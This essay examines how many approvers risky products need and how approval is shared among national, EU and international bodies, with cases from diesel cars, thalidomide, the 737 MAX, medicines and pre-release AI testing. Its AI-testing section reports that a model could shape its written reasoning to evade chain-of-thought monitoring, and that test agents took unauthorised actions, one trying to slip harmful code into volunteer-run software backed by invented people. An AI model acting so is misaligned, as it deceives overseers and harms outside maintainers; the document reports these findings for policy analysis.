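Suppose a reviewer approves 10% of bad AI systems and 90% of good ones. If two such reviewers judge independently and both must approve, 1% of bad systems pass (0.1 × 0.1) and 81% of good ones do (0.9 × 0.9). If either approval is enough, a system fails only when both reviewers refuse it. That happens to 81% of bad systems and 1% of good ones, so 19% of bad systems and 99% of good ones pass.

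An applicant might be allowed to try 27 authorities, as many as the EU has member states, and need only one approval. A bad system would then be blocked only if all 27 refused it. If each authority has a 90% chance of refusing it, the probability that all 27 do is 0.9^27, or about 6%.

| Rule | Bad systems that pass | Good systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
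| Either of two | 19% | 99% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| All of 27 | almost none | 6% |
| Any of 27 | 94% | almost all |

Requiring a second approval cuts wrong approvals from 10% of bad systems to 1% and raises wrong refusals from 10% of good systems to 19%. Both rates change by 9 percentage points, so if one application in ten is for a bad system, the second approval is worth having only when a wrong approval does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. That could well be true of a triage tool that overlooks dying children, but it is probably not true of software that schedules the hospital's cleaners. For the scheduling software, the second reviewer would do more good by reconsidering systems that the first reviewer refused.

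A majority vote among three reviewers reduces both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) extended their analysis to committees in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* and weighed the gain from more reviews against the cost of doing them. In this example, each file needs a little over two reviews on average, because the third reviewer reads only the 18% of files on which the other two disagree.

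### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. But two offices that run the same test will tend to miss the same faults. In the extreme case, where the second office always repeats the first one's answer, both rules give the same result as a single reviewer, 10% and 90%.

Suppose the second reviewer copies the first reviewer half the time and otherwise judges independently. If both must approve, 5.5% of bad systems pass, compared with 1% when the reviewers always judge independently, and 85.5% of good systems pass, compared with 81%. If either approval is enough, 14.5% of bad systems pass instead of 19%, and 94.5% of good ones instead of 99%. Copying therefore weakens the protection from requiring both approvals, but makes accepting either one less dangerous.

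Shared evidence has the same effect as shared methods. If the company behind the triage tool sends every approver the same trial data, and the trial included hardly any children, parents learn little more from ten approvals than from one. An approver who tries the tool on new patients adds more information than one who only reviews the same trial data.

### Choosing the approver

Mutual recognition makes one authority's approval valid in all the others' territories, so it puts the "any one suffices" rule into law. Few applicants could exploit it as fully as the 94% figure implies. Each application costs money and takes months of work, and a refusal alerts the other authorities. EU law also restricts repeat attempts. A carmaker may apply for approval of a given vehicle type in only one member state. A medical device company may not apply to two certification bodies at once, and it must disclose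 earlier refusals.

An applicant that already knows which authority is lenient needs only one application. If one authority passes 40% of bad systems while the other 26 pass 10%, and every maker of a bad system goes to the lenient one, wrong approvals quadruple. This is forum shopping, and certification bodies that live on applicants' fees have a reason to attract it. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with dangerous flaws and found a certification body in Slovakia that was willing to pass it. One sting can't show how common this was, and the EU has since tightened its rules for these bodies. But the triage company could still choose among certification bodies across the EU. (It may have innocent reasons for its choice, such as language, expertise or a shorter queue, so an authority's popularity doesn't prove that it is lax.)

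### Diesel cars in Europe

A carmaker needs approval from only one national authority to sell a new type of car in every EU member state. Volkswagen put software in its diesel cars that recognised the official laboratory test and fully controlled emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only during the test. About 8.5 million of these cars were in Europe. The US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the fraud in September 2015.

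Requiring more European approvals would hardly have helped, because the software would have fooled every authority that used the same test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Federal and Californian regulators followed up, and Volkswagen admitted to the software only after they threatened to withhold approval from its next models. These regulators had different evidence from the European authorities and could refuse approval themselves.

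Mutual recognition did more damage once people knew about the problem. *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*, a set of questions and answers on the later reform, explains that only the state that had approved a car could correct the problem. Neither other states nor the European Commission could start a recall. In 2016 German officials reported that some Fiat models seemed to turn down their emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy had approved the cars and rejected the finding, and Germany could do little except complain. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy in 2017, but these were slower than a recall.

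In 2018 the EU adopted a reform that left approval with the member states but ended the approving state's sole power to correct mistakes. Any national authority that finds a car violating the rules can now demand a recall. The Commission can test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle, according to the Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*. A fault in 100,000 cars could therefore cost a manufacturer €3 billion. Autovista24's *European Commission gains greater authority over approval of new car models* (2018) adds that the Commission can order recalls, and that each state must check at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered. Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts* reports that the Commission's research centre received extra staff and two new laboratories for this work.

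The reform's results are hard to isolate. New diesel cars now emit far less on the road, but the EU began requiring road tests for new models in 2017, three years before the Commission's powers took effect. The better test probably explains most of the improvement. There seems to be no public record of the Commission fining a carmaker under the new rules, which could mean that the threat of fines deters carmakers or that the Commission is reluctant to impose them. Changing who may order a recall does not fix inaccurate testing, which Skupniewicz, in *The vehicle type approval framework regulation (2018/858)*, names as a cause of the scandal alongside the approval system and fraud by manufacturers.

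### Thalidomide

In 1957 a West German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness. An American company applied to sell it in the US in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. At the time a drug could go on sale after 60 days if the agency raised no objection, so she had to keep objecting.

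In November 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany within days. By most estimates it had harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The Food and Drug Administration counted 17 in the US, where the company seeking approval had already given tablets to over a thousand doctors for supposed trials.

Under mutual recognition, thalidomide would have reached American pharmacies years earlier. But the case is weaker evidence about the number of approvers than it seems, because neither Britain nor West Germany then required a national regulator to review a medicine's safety before sale. Kelsey was closer to being the only serious approver than the second one. Her main worry was nerve damage, though she also asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, and the delay lasted long enough for decisive evidence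 of birth defects to arrive from abroad. A country that approves later can learn from one that approved earlier, but only because patients there took the risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Other countries' authorities also had to approve the aircraft, but they relied largely on the American certificate. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 people on the first and 157 on the second.

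So the plane had many approvals, but they rested largely on one review. In October 2019, a panel of experts from ten aviation authorities reported that the documents Boeing gave the FAA had never presented the software as a complete and integrated function. Authorities that relied on the FAA's conclusions had the same gap in their own reviews.

Separate authorities were more useful after the second crash. China grounded the plane on 11 March, while the FAA was still saying publicly that it was airworthy. Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, and the US on 13 March. FAA officials said they had waited for data linking the two crashes, and a regulator that grounds aircraft without data will sometimes be wrong. In this case the authorities that acted earlier were right, and they could act because each had kept the power to close its own airspace.

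Foreign authorities could have grounded the plane without American permission, but none did after the first crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the plane fly while Boeing worked on the software. The estimate did not become public for another year, so foreign authorities lacked what would have been their best reason to ground the plane.

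The authorities also lifted their bans at different times. The US did so in November 2020, and the EU followed in January 2021 after running its own tests and adding some instructions for pilots. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the plane until January 2023. If the repaired aircraft was safe in 2020, China's delay was a wrong refusal that lasted two years, although low demand during the pandemic and a trade dispute with the US may have contributed to it.

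### British and American tests of frontier models

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, both test frontier models before release. AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access and has no legal power to stop a release, so its tests provide advice rather than a second approval. AISI's tests still show how much a separate reviewer can add.

The best public record is in developers' system cards, the reports on testing and safeguards that accompany a new model. Transformer reported in July that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has about $15 million in funding this year. AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

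OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that AISI tested whether people can still monitor the model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Astra followed instructions about what to put in that reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for its predecessor. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so. AISI also had too little time to finish testing Astra on longer tasks. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card for the next version, reports that AISI and a private company, Irregular, ran the outside cybersecurity tests of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over the earlier Astra. A developer with only one of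 these testers would have had less reason to question the result.

CAISI's absence from some cards doesn't prove that it did little. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that CAISI's researchers tested the model's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits CAISI with finding two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, these flaws let CAISI's team take over the agent's session about half the time. Developers also choose what to include in their cards, and CAISI can no longer publish its own assessments.

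A reviewer that can see a model only when another reviewer allows it is not fully independent, however different its tests are. Britain's access to new models has depended partly on American consent. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it first, and told the institute that no organisation outside the US had the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep further models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Access has since improved. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that a British minister announced in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI also tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, according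 to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A developer can change a model's safeguards more easily before release than after. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that findings from earlier government tests led Anthropic to change its defences. If American tests come first and take up most of the time before launch, British findings may arrive too late to prompt such changes.

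Testers make mistakes too. In AISI's hardest simulated attack on a company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the researchers then disclosed a setup error, which had started the models further inside the network than intended. An approver relying on that result alone might overestimate the danger and refuse a model it should approve. A separate tester with its own network would be unlikely to make the same error.

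### Noticing and undoing a wrong approval

The harm from a wrong approval grows until someone notices the problem, someone with the power to withdraw the product does so, and the withdrawal takes effect. The number of approvers affects each of these steps.

Outsiders often notice the harm from a wrong approval. A paediatrician identified the harm from thalidomide, and university researchers found the diesel cars' excess emissions. Comparisons between places make this work easier. If hospitals in one region adopt the triage tool and those in the next do not, a rise in children's deaths in the first region alone is a warning. If a national approver lets every hospital start on the same day, officials can only compare deaths before and after, and a bad flu season could hide the tool's effect or be mistaken for it. A central approver can avoid this problem by staggering the launch, which tends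 to happen without planning when approvers decide separately.

An official who withdraws an approval may have to admit a mistake, which is a reason to give someone else that power as well. The EU did this for cars in 2018, and a government that delegates approvals can do something similar by keeping the right to take back the delegated power. But each additional authority that can withdraw a product could also do so wrongly.

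How far an error has spread depends on the product. Volkswagen sold the diesel cars for about seven years, and repairing them meant recalling millions from their owners. Airlines had fewer than 400 Boeing 737 MAX jets when authorities grounded the model, and could keep them all on the ground within days. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 almost at once, but nobody can recall a model's weights after they have been published.

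A second approval before release is therefore most valuable for published weights, because a mistake there is permanent. It is less valuable for a model that the developer can switch off, unless serious harm could happen in the first few hours, such as attackers using the model to break into a bank.

Withdrawing a hosted model in one country may do little to protect that country. Britain could forbid British hospitals to use an American model, to protect patients from its mistakes, but it could not stop someone in a third country from using the model to attack those hospitals' computers. Only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could block that use.

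### What another review costs

Two six-month reviews of the triage tool take a year if the second starts when the first ends. Running them side by side saves time, but the company has to answer two sets of questions at once and wait for the slower decision. If each authority has an independent 80% chance of finishing within six months, there is a 64% chance that two will both finish on time, and about a 1 in 400 chance that all 27 will.

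The loss falls on patients as well as the company. If the tool would prevent ten deaths a year, six months of extra delay would mean five more deaths, and the 9% of good tools that a second approver wrongly refuses may never reach patients. Reviewers may also work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes, so the real gain in safety can be smaller than calculated.

Testing can itself be dangerous. Ticong reports that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions in AISI's cybersecurity tests, including 17 by Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards. One agent tried to slip harmful code into open-source software maintained by outside volunteers, and invented people to vouch for it. A person rejected the code and investigators found no real harm, but Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests afterwards.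 Every additional tester needs access to a model without its usual protections and has to contain it.

Caution can also make an approved product wrongly refuse requests. The safeguards Anthropic added before bringing back Fable 5 blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Help Net Security reports that by November, Fable 5.2 was blocking about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic said its protection was just as strong. If so, many of the earlier blocks had been unnecessary.

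Wrong refusals of whole products are harder to notice, because the people who would have benefited don't know it. Separate approvers can help, since people in other countries can see what they are missing when one country approves a product. From 1965, British doctors could prescribe the heart drug propranolol for angina, a kind of chest pain. The US regulator approved it for irregular heartbeats in 1967 but not for angina until 1973. Critics of what became known as the "drug lag" could point to years of British experience with such medicines. If one authority had refused the drug for both countries, critics would not have had the evidence from British patients.

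## Approval above the nation: medicines, aviation and proposals for AI

British patients got propranolol for angina eight years before American patients did, because each country had its own approval body. The EU's 27 countries now share one approval body for many new medicines. In aviation, national authorities still make the approval decisions, and an international body checks how well they do it. Proposals for international approval of AI mostly follow one of these two models.

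### One medicines review for 27 countries

A company with a new cancer drug must apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) rather than to Europe's national regulators one at a time. The European Commission's *Authorisation procedures* lists the medicines that must take this central route, including biotechnology products, medicines for rare diseases, and new active substances for cancer, AIDS, diabetes and neurodegenerative disorders. Other medicines may use it if, for example, they contain a new active substance or are a significant innovation.

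Most of EMA's reviewers come from national agencies. Member states nominate most of the members of its committee for human medicines. Two of those members lead each review, usually with assessors from their own agencies. EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes what happens next.

1. The two teams study the company's evidence and write separate reports. Other committee members check their reasoning, and national inspectors may visit a factory or trial site.
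2. By day 120, the committee agrees on a list of questions. The clock then stops, usually for three months, while the company answers.
3. By day 180, the committee sends any remaining questions, and the clock usually stops for another month.
4. By day 210, the committee recommends approval or refusal, by majority if it can't reach consensus. EMA publishes any dissenting opinions with the dissenters' names.
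5. The European Commission sends a draft decision to the member states for comment and makes the final decision within 67 days of the committee's opinion.

A company that disagrees with the opinion can ask for a re-examination, which two new members lead using the same evidence. In 2025 the committee rejected Rezurock, a treatment for a complication of transplants, then recommended it after a re-examination in January 2026. Patients who think the committee has approved a dangerous drug can't ask for a re-examination.

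According to EMA's *KEY FIGURES IN 2025*, the committee recommended 104 medicines that year and rejected seven. Companies withdrew another 20 applications before the committee gave an opinion, mostly because their data were too weak. About one application in five therefore failed, mostly through withdrawal. The whole process took 421 days on average, 13 fewer than in 2024. EMA and the Commission have at most 277 days between them, so if both kept to their limits, companies spent at least 144 days on average answering questions.

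HealthStat.gr's *Δημοσιεύτηκε η νέα φαρμακευτική νομοθεσία στην Ευρώπη* (2026) reports that a new EU medicines law, published on 3 December 2026, will cut EMA's limit from 210 days to 180 when it starts to apply in December 2028. Companies may still take as long as before to answer questions.

EU approval lets a company sell its medicine in every member state, but no country has to pay for it. Each government decides price and reimbursement for itself, so an approved drug can still be out of reach for patients in some countries. CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Pachetul farmaceutic al UE, aproape de adoptarea finală* notes that what Romanian patients gain from the new law will depend partly on these national decisions.

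Many medicines outside the compulsory list, including most generic drugs, use mutual recognition or a similar procedure. The other countries have 90 days to respond to the first country's assessment and can refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. If they can't settle a disagreement, EMA's committee reviews the case and the Commission makes a binding decision. Mutual recognition takes less work than a central review, but it relies mainly on one national agency, which the company can choose. The committee chooses the lead reviewers under the central route, which makes forum shopping much harder.

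Relying on another approver still takes time. Britain, outside the EU, can base its medicine approvals on EU decisions. In January 2024, approvals based on EU decisions took 195 days on average, compared with 333 for applications that Britain reviewed itself, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicine approval times in Europe to be cut by almost 15%*. The legal limits were 67 and 210 days respectively. The regulator had a backlog at the time, which it said it had cleared by December, so normal times are probably much shorter.

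### Checking the approvers in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards. National authorities, not ICAO, certify aircraft and license pilots. ICAO audits those authorities through a programme called USOAP. The audits aim to assess each country's capability to oversee safety, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. Auditors go through a standard set of questions, such as whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors.

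ICAO publishes the results as a percentage score for each area of oversight, and its *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone compare a country with the global average. The most serious finding, a "significant safety concern", means that the government isn't supervising aviation well enough, not that a particular airline is unsafe.

In 2018, 56 of 185 countries had an overall ICAO score below 60%. Scores can also be out of date. ICAO's *Safety Monitoring* records only 13 full audits that year, along with 15 visits to validate countries' progress and 20 remote checks.

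The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground an airline, so other countries impose the consequences of a bad audit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the American regulator, the FAA, checks whether foreign authorities meet ICAO's standards and can bar a country's airlines from the US if its authority doesn't. China and the EU have related rules.

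Thailand met only 21 of 100 criteria in a January 2015 audit, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that March, ICAO published a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's rating until 2025. Even with common standards, countries can disagree for years about whether an authority meets them.

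An authority can also pass an audit and still approve something dangerous, because auditors examine its laws, staff and procedures but do not repeat its decisions. The Air Current reports that ICAO audited the FAA and found no significant safety concern while American lawmakers were questioning the agency's oversight of Boeing. The FAA had plenty of engineers and detailed rules when it certified the 737 MAX.

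Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of the decline must be due to better aircraft and navigation, and ICAO's audits began only in 1999.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose a similar system for civilian AI. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. A developer would apply to its own national regulator, not to the organisation.

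In one version, each certified country would license

- the development and release of models trained with more than, for example, 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act
- the companies that train such models
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Countries would enforce the standards by refusing imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

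Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting the standards would cost a country 10 a year and that its AI-related exports bring in profits of 40. If the participating countries buy 20% of those exports, staying out costs 8, so the country doesn't join. If they buy 50%, staying out costs 20, so it does. The tipping point is 25%. Every large market that joins gives others a reason to follow, but one that leaves could push the share back below 25%. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a key country's exit could set off a chain of departures.

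In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Countries are often reluctant to punish a violator because each would rather leave the cost to the others. Under this rule, the restrictions would apply automatically, and lifting them would take political effort.

Governments would have to let the organisation audit their regulators, and might have to cut off trade with important partners. Small countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf. A developer refused a licence could go to its own country's courts. A country that lost its certificate might challenge the trade restrictions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the countries imposing them would have to show that they were necessary. Trager and colleagues expect well-designed restrictions to pass that test. However, the WTO's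 appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, so a country that lost a case could leave it unresolved by appealing. People harmed by a model licensed in another country would have no obvious route of appeal except to the regulator that approved it.

The trade restrictions would also be harder to enforce for software than for aircraft. An airport can turn away a plane, but anyone can download published weights, and nobody can tell from a car whether an uncertified model helped design its brakes. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical products. Their system would put the most pressure on countries that need to import chips or want to sell AI services openly.

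### An international body that approves models itself

Other proposals give an international body power over individual models. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an authority that could inspect and test the most capable systems and restrict their deployment. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause their development.

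Calling such a body an "IAEA for AI" can be misleading, because the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators license the reactors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar division. An international agency would set standards, monitor and inspect, and national law would impose any requirement for approval before a training run.

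If an international body approved AI models directly, a government would have to stop its own company from releasing a model that the body had refused. EU countries accept this for medicines, but they had already agreed to binding EU law and a common court. The US and China have no similar agreement with each other.

A country might also let a developer train or use a model in secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If each layer independently had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 95% (1 − 0.6^6). The real figure could be much lower, because a government that can silence its engineers may also be able to tamper with the devices, and much of the technology still needs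 development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that verification is likely to be much easier if the rules cover only the most capable systems.

The treaty would also have to specify who could appeal. If it copied the medicines procedure, a developer could get a second review by different assessors, but a country that thought an approval was dangerous could not. Giving every member that right would protect small countries, but it would also let a government delay a competitor's model.

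### Objections and replies

An international approver would be further from voters than a national one. Voters would elect a government, which would appoint a delegate with one vote among many. EMA partly answers this objection by publishing its assessments and any dissents, with the dissenters' names, so the public knows more about its decisions than about the secret American review of frontier models. But no electorate can remove EMA's committee. Certifying countries avoids much of the problem because approval stays with a national regulator.

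The countries with the leading AI developers might also dominate an international approval body. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. They argue that powerful countries may not join without extra influence, and they would balance that influence with seats for countries that have no frontier developers. Those countries currently have almost no say over the models their people use, so even a minority of the votes could be an improvement.

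Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle to direct approval. Inspectors who test a frontier model could learn how its developer built it. The White House reportedly asked American companies to hold models back from testers in Britain, a close ally, so it is unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors. Certification reduces this risk because each government inspects its own companies, but some risk remains because the people who write the standards need to know what the newest methods can do. The IAEA handles national intelligence by restricting it to a few staff and accepting private briefings, but Trager and colleagues doubt that such measures would fully solve the problem for AI.

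Agreement could take years, and the result might be hard to change. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns that a central institution may be slow and brittle, and that locking in a bad design could be worse than having separate bodies. Trager and colleagues point out that in 1944, 52 governments took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. Most of those governments were wartime allies, though, and the Soviet Union stayed away, joining ICAO only in 1970. Trager and colleagues also suggest starting with a small group of countries.

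ICAO's history only partly answers the objection that some countries wouldn't join an international approval system for AI. ICAO was useful for 26 years without the Soviet Union, but a badly regulated Soviet airliner mostly endangered its own passengers, whereas an AI model from an uncertified country could help someone attack a hospital anywhere. Limits on chip exports might slow such a country down, but they can't remove the models it already has.

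### Where matters stand in late 2026

No international body approves AI models. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for 27 countries, but developers don't need its permission before release.

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

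President Trump ruled out going much further than that. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the US would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America was ahead.

Even the incident channel depends on national rules that are incomplete. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Three US states require such reports from frontier developers, but the federal bill that would require them has not passed.

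Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. There seems to be no public report that the separate AI dialogue held its session planned for November.

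Neither government has agreed to require the other's consent, or an international body's, before a developer releases a model. If an American model broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials might hear about it through the new channel, but they would have had no say in the model's release.

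## Ways to divide approval between levels

Within a country or the EU, two levels of government often share authority over an approval. They do this in at least seven ways, which differ in who decides first, what triggers the other level's involvement, and what tends to go wrong.

### Sorting projects by size and risk

Under rules from 2006, India sorts large projects into categories before review. The national environment ministry decides on Category A projects, such as coal power stations of 500 megawatts or more, and an expert authority in each state decides on Category B. A project's location also matters, because size alone is a poor guide to spillovers. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court holds State authorities responsible for grant of environmental clearances* explains that the ministry also decides on Category B projects at sensitive sites, including critically polluted areas, eco-sensitive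 zones and borders with other states or countries.

Sorting projects saves the ministry's time for the biggest cases, but only if everyone agrees on the category. In 2025 India's Supreme Court had to decide whether the location rule applied to housing and office developments. A court order had suspended the government's new rules while the case was pending, and King Stubb & Kasiva's *Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Clearance Requirements For Large-Scale Construction Projects* reports the government's claim that more than 700 projects were waiting in Maharashtra alone. The court left building projects to the states and, according to Verdictum, agreed that the ministry could not consider projects from the whole country. A second Supreme Court judgment that year records that a 2006 meeting chaired by the prime minister had excluded building projects from the location rule to promote decentralisation.

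The rulings ended the dispute, but a state can now approve a huge housing estate beside its neighbour's border without central review. No one seems to have systematically compared the ministry's decisions with the states'. Applicants can also avoid central review by keeping a project just under a size limit. An Indian company could plan a 490-megawatt power station, and an AI developer facing a threshold of 10^26 computing operations could train a model with slightly fewer.

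### Approving a product centrally and its use locally

A California farmer needs approval from three levels of government to spray one of the more hazardous pesticides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the state must each register the product, and the county agricultural commissioner must give the farmer a permit to use it. The farmer must also notify the commissioner, normally at least 24 hours before spraying. The commissioner can refuse or set conditions, such as a wider unsprayed strip beside a school.

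The EPA can evaluate a pesticide's toxicity without knowing where schools are, and a county can take their location into account without repeating the evaluation. The county can restrict a registered pesticide but can't allow one that the EPA has banned.

The arrangement fails if local officials assume the earlier approvals settled the matter. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded in 2019 that commissioners were not properly considering safer alternatives or the combined effect of several pesticides. If the commissioner doesn't check the combined effect, nobody does, because a national approver can't know what neighbouring farms will spray in the same week.

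### A central minimum that one state may exceed

The Clean Water Act lets every state set stricter standards than the federal minimum, but for new cars Congress lets only California do so. A carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a model in the US and another from California's air regulator to sell it in California. California must get a waiver from the EPA before enforcing a stricter standard, and the EPA can refuse only on limited grounds. Other states may copy California's standard but can't write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules instead of fifty.

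California has obtained dozens of waivers since the late 1960s, and national standards have often followed its own. But its freedom to set them depends on who governs in Washington. The EPA refused a waiver for greenhouse gas limits in 2008 and granted it in 2009, after a change of president. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored it in 2022. In 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three more, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued. Carmakers plan their models years ahead, and a permanent floor or a permanent ceiling might have given them more certainty.

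### Delegated approval that the centre can take back

American hospitals need a licence for the radioactive material they use to treat cancer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handed most of this licensing to the states through formal agreements. The NRC reports that 40 states now issue about 16,000 licences, roughly 90% of the national total. A state can use its own laws, but the NRC must first find that the state's programme protects the public adequately and is compatible with the federal one.

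The NRC then audits each state every few years, with help from officials of other states. The auditors check staffing, overdue inspections, the quality of licences and the response to incidents. *Placement of the Mississippi Agreement State Program on Probation* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2022) lists the possible responses to a weak programme, from monitoring and heightened oversight to probation, suspension and termination. The NRC must give the state notice and the chance of a hearing before it takes the power back (US Code, reproduced by CustomsMobile).

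Mississippi went on probation in September 2022, after the NRC rated its programme unsatisfactory in four of six areas, including the quality of its licensing. Auditors told the state to recheck every medical licence it had issued since April 2017 to make sure the people named on them were qualified. The state later amended the affected licences, some of which may have been wrong for five years.

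Mississippi's probation ended in late 2023. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mississippi Final IMPEP Report* (2025) describes a much healthier programme, with the equivalent of 8.5 full-time staff for 222 licences and no overdue inspections. The NRC returned the state to routine oversight. So the state improved while keeping its power, though it might have hired more staff even without probation.

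The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Ends Probation of Mississippi's Agreement State Regulatory Program* (2023) notes that the agency had used probation only once before. That was in Georgia, where auditors found too few staff in 2008 and worse performance four years later, according to the public broadcaster GPB. A problem can therefore persist after an audit finds it. Audits are also becoming less frequent. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance-Based Extension to Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program Review Cycles* (2026), many states on four-year cycles will wait five years between audits, and the best performers will wait six. Mississippi's next audit is due in February 2030, although its officials warned an Organization of Agreement States conference (2025) that losing one key employee could cause trouble again.

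The threat to take licensing back also has limits, because the NRC handles only about 1,800 licences and would struggle if several large states failed at once.

### Overriding an unreasonable local permit

Under the Clean Air Act, states usually decide whether a company may build a major source of pollution in an area with clean air. The permit must require the "best available control technology", which the state chooses case by case after weighing cost against pollution.

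In the late 1990s, the company running the Red Dog zinc mine in northwest Alaska wanted to add a diesel generator. State officials first found that a technology that removes 90% of nitrogen oxides was feasible and affordable. They later accepted the company's preferred alternative, which removes 30%, because they said the better one cost too much. The company had refused to supply the financial data needed to check this. The EPA ordered construction to stop, and Alaska challenged the order in court.

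In *Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the EPA's orders by 5 votes to 4. The majority held that the EPA may stop construction if the state's choice of technology is unreasonable, given the criteria in the law and the state's own record. The EPA has to prove that the choice is unreasonable, and preferring a different technology is not enough. Alaska could still approve the weaker technology if it produced evidence to justify it. The EPA can only block a decision that the state can't defend, whereas a British minister who calls in a planning case makes the decision in place of the council. The four dissenters thought Congress had left the choice to the states, whose own courts could correct mistakes.

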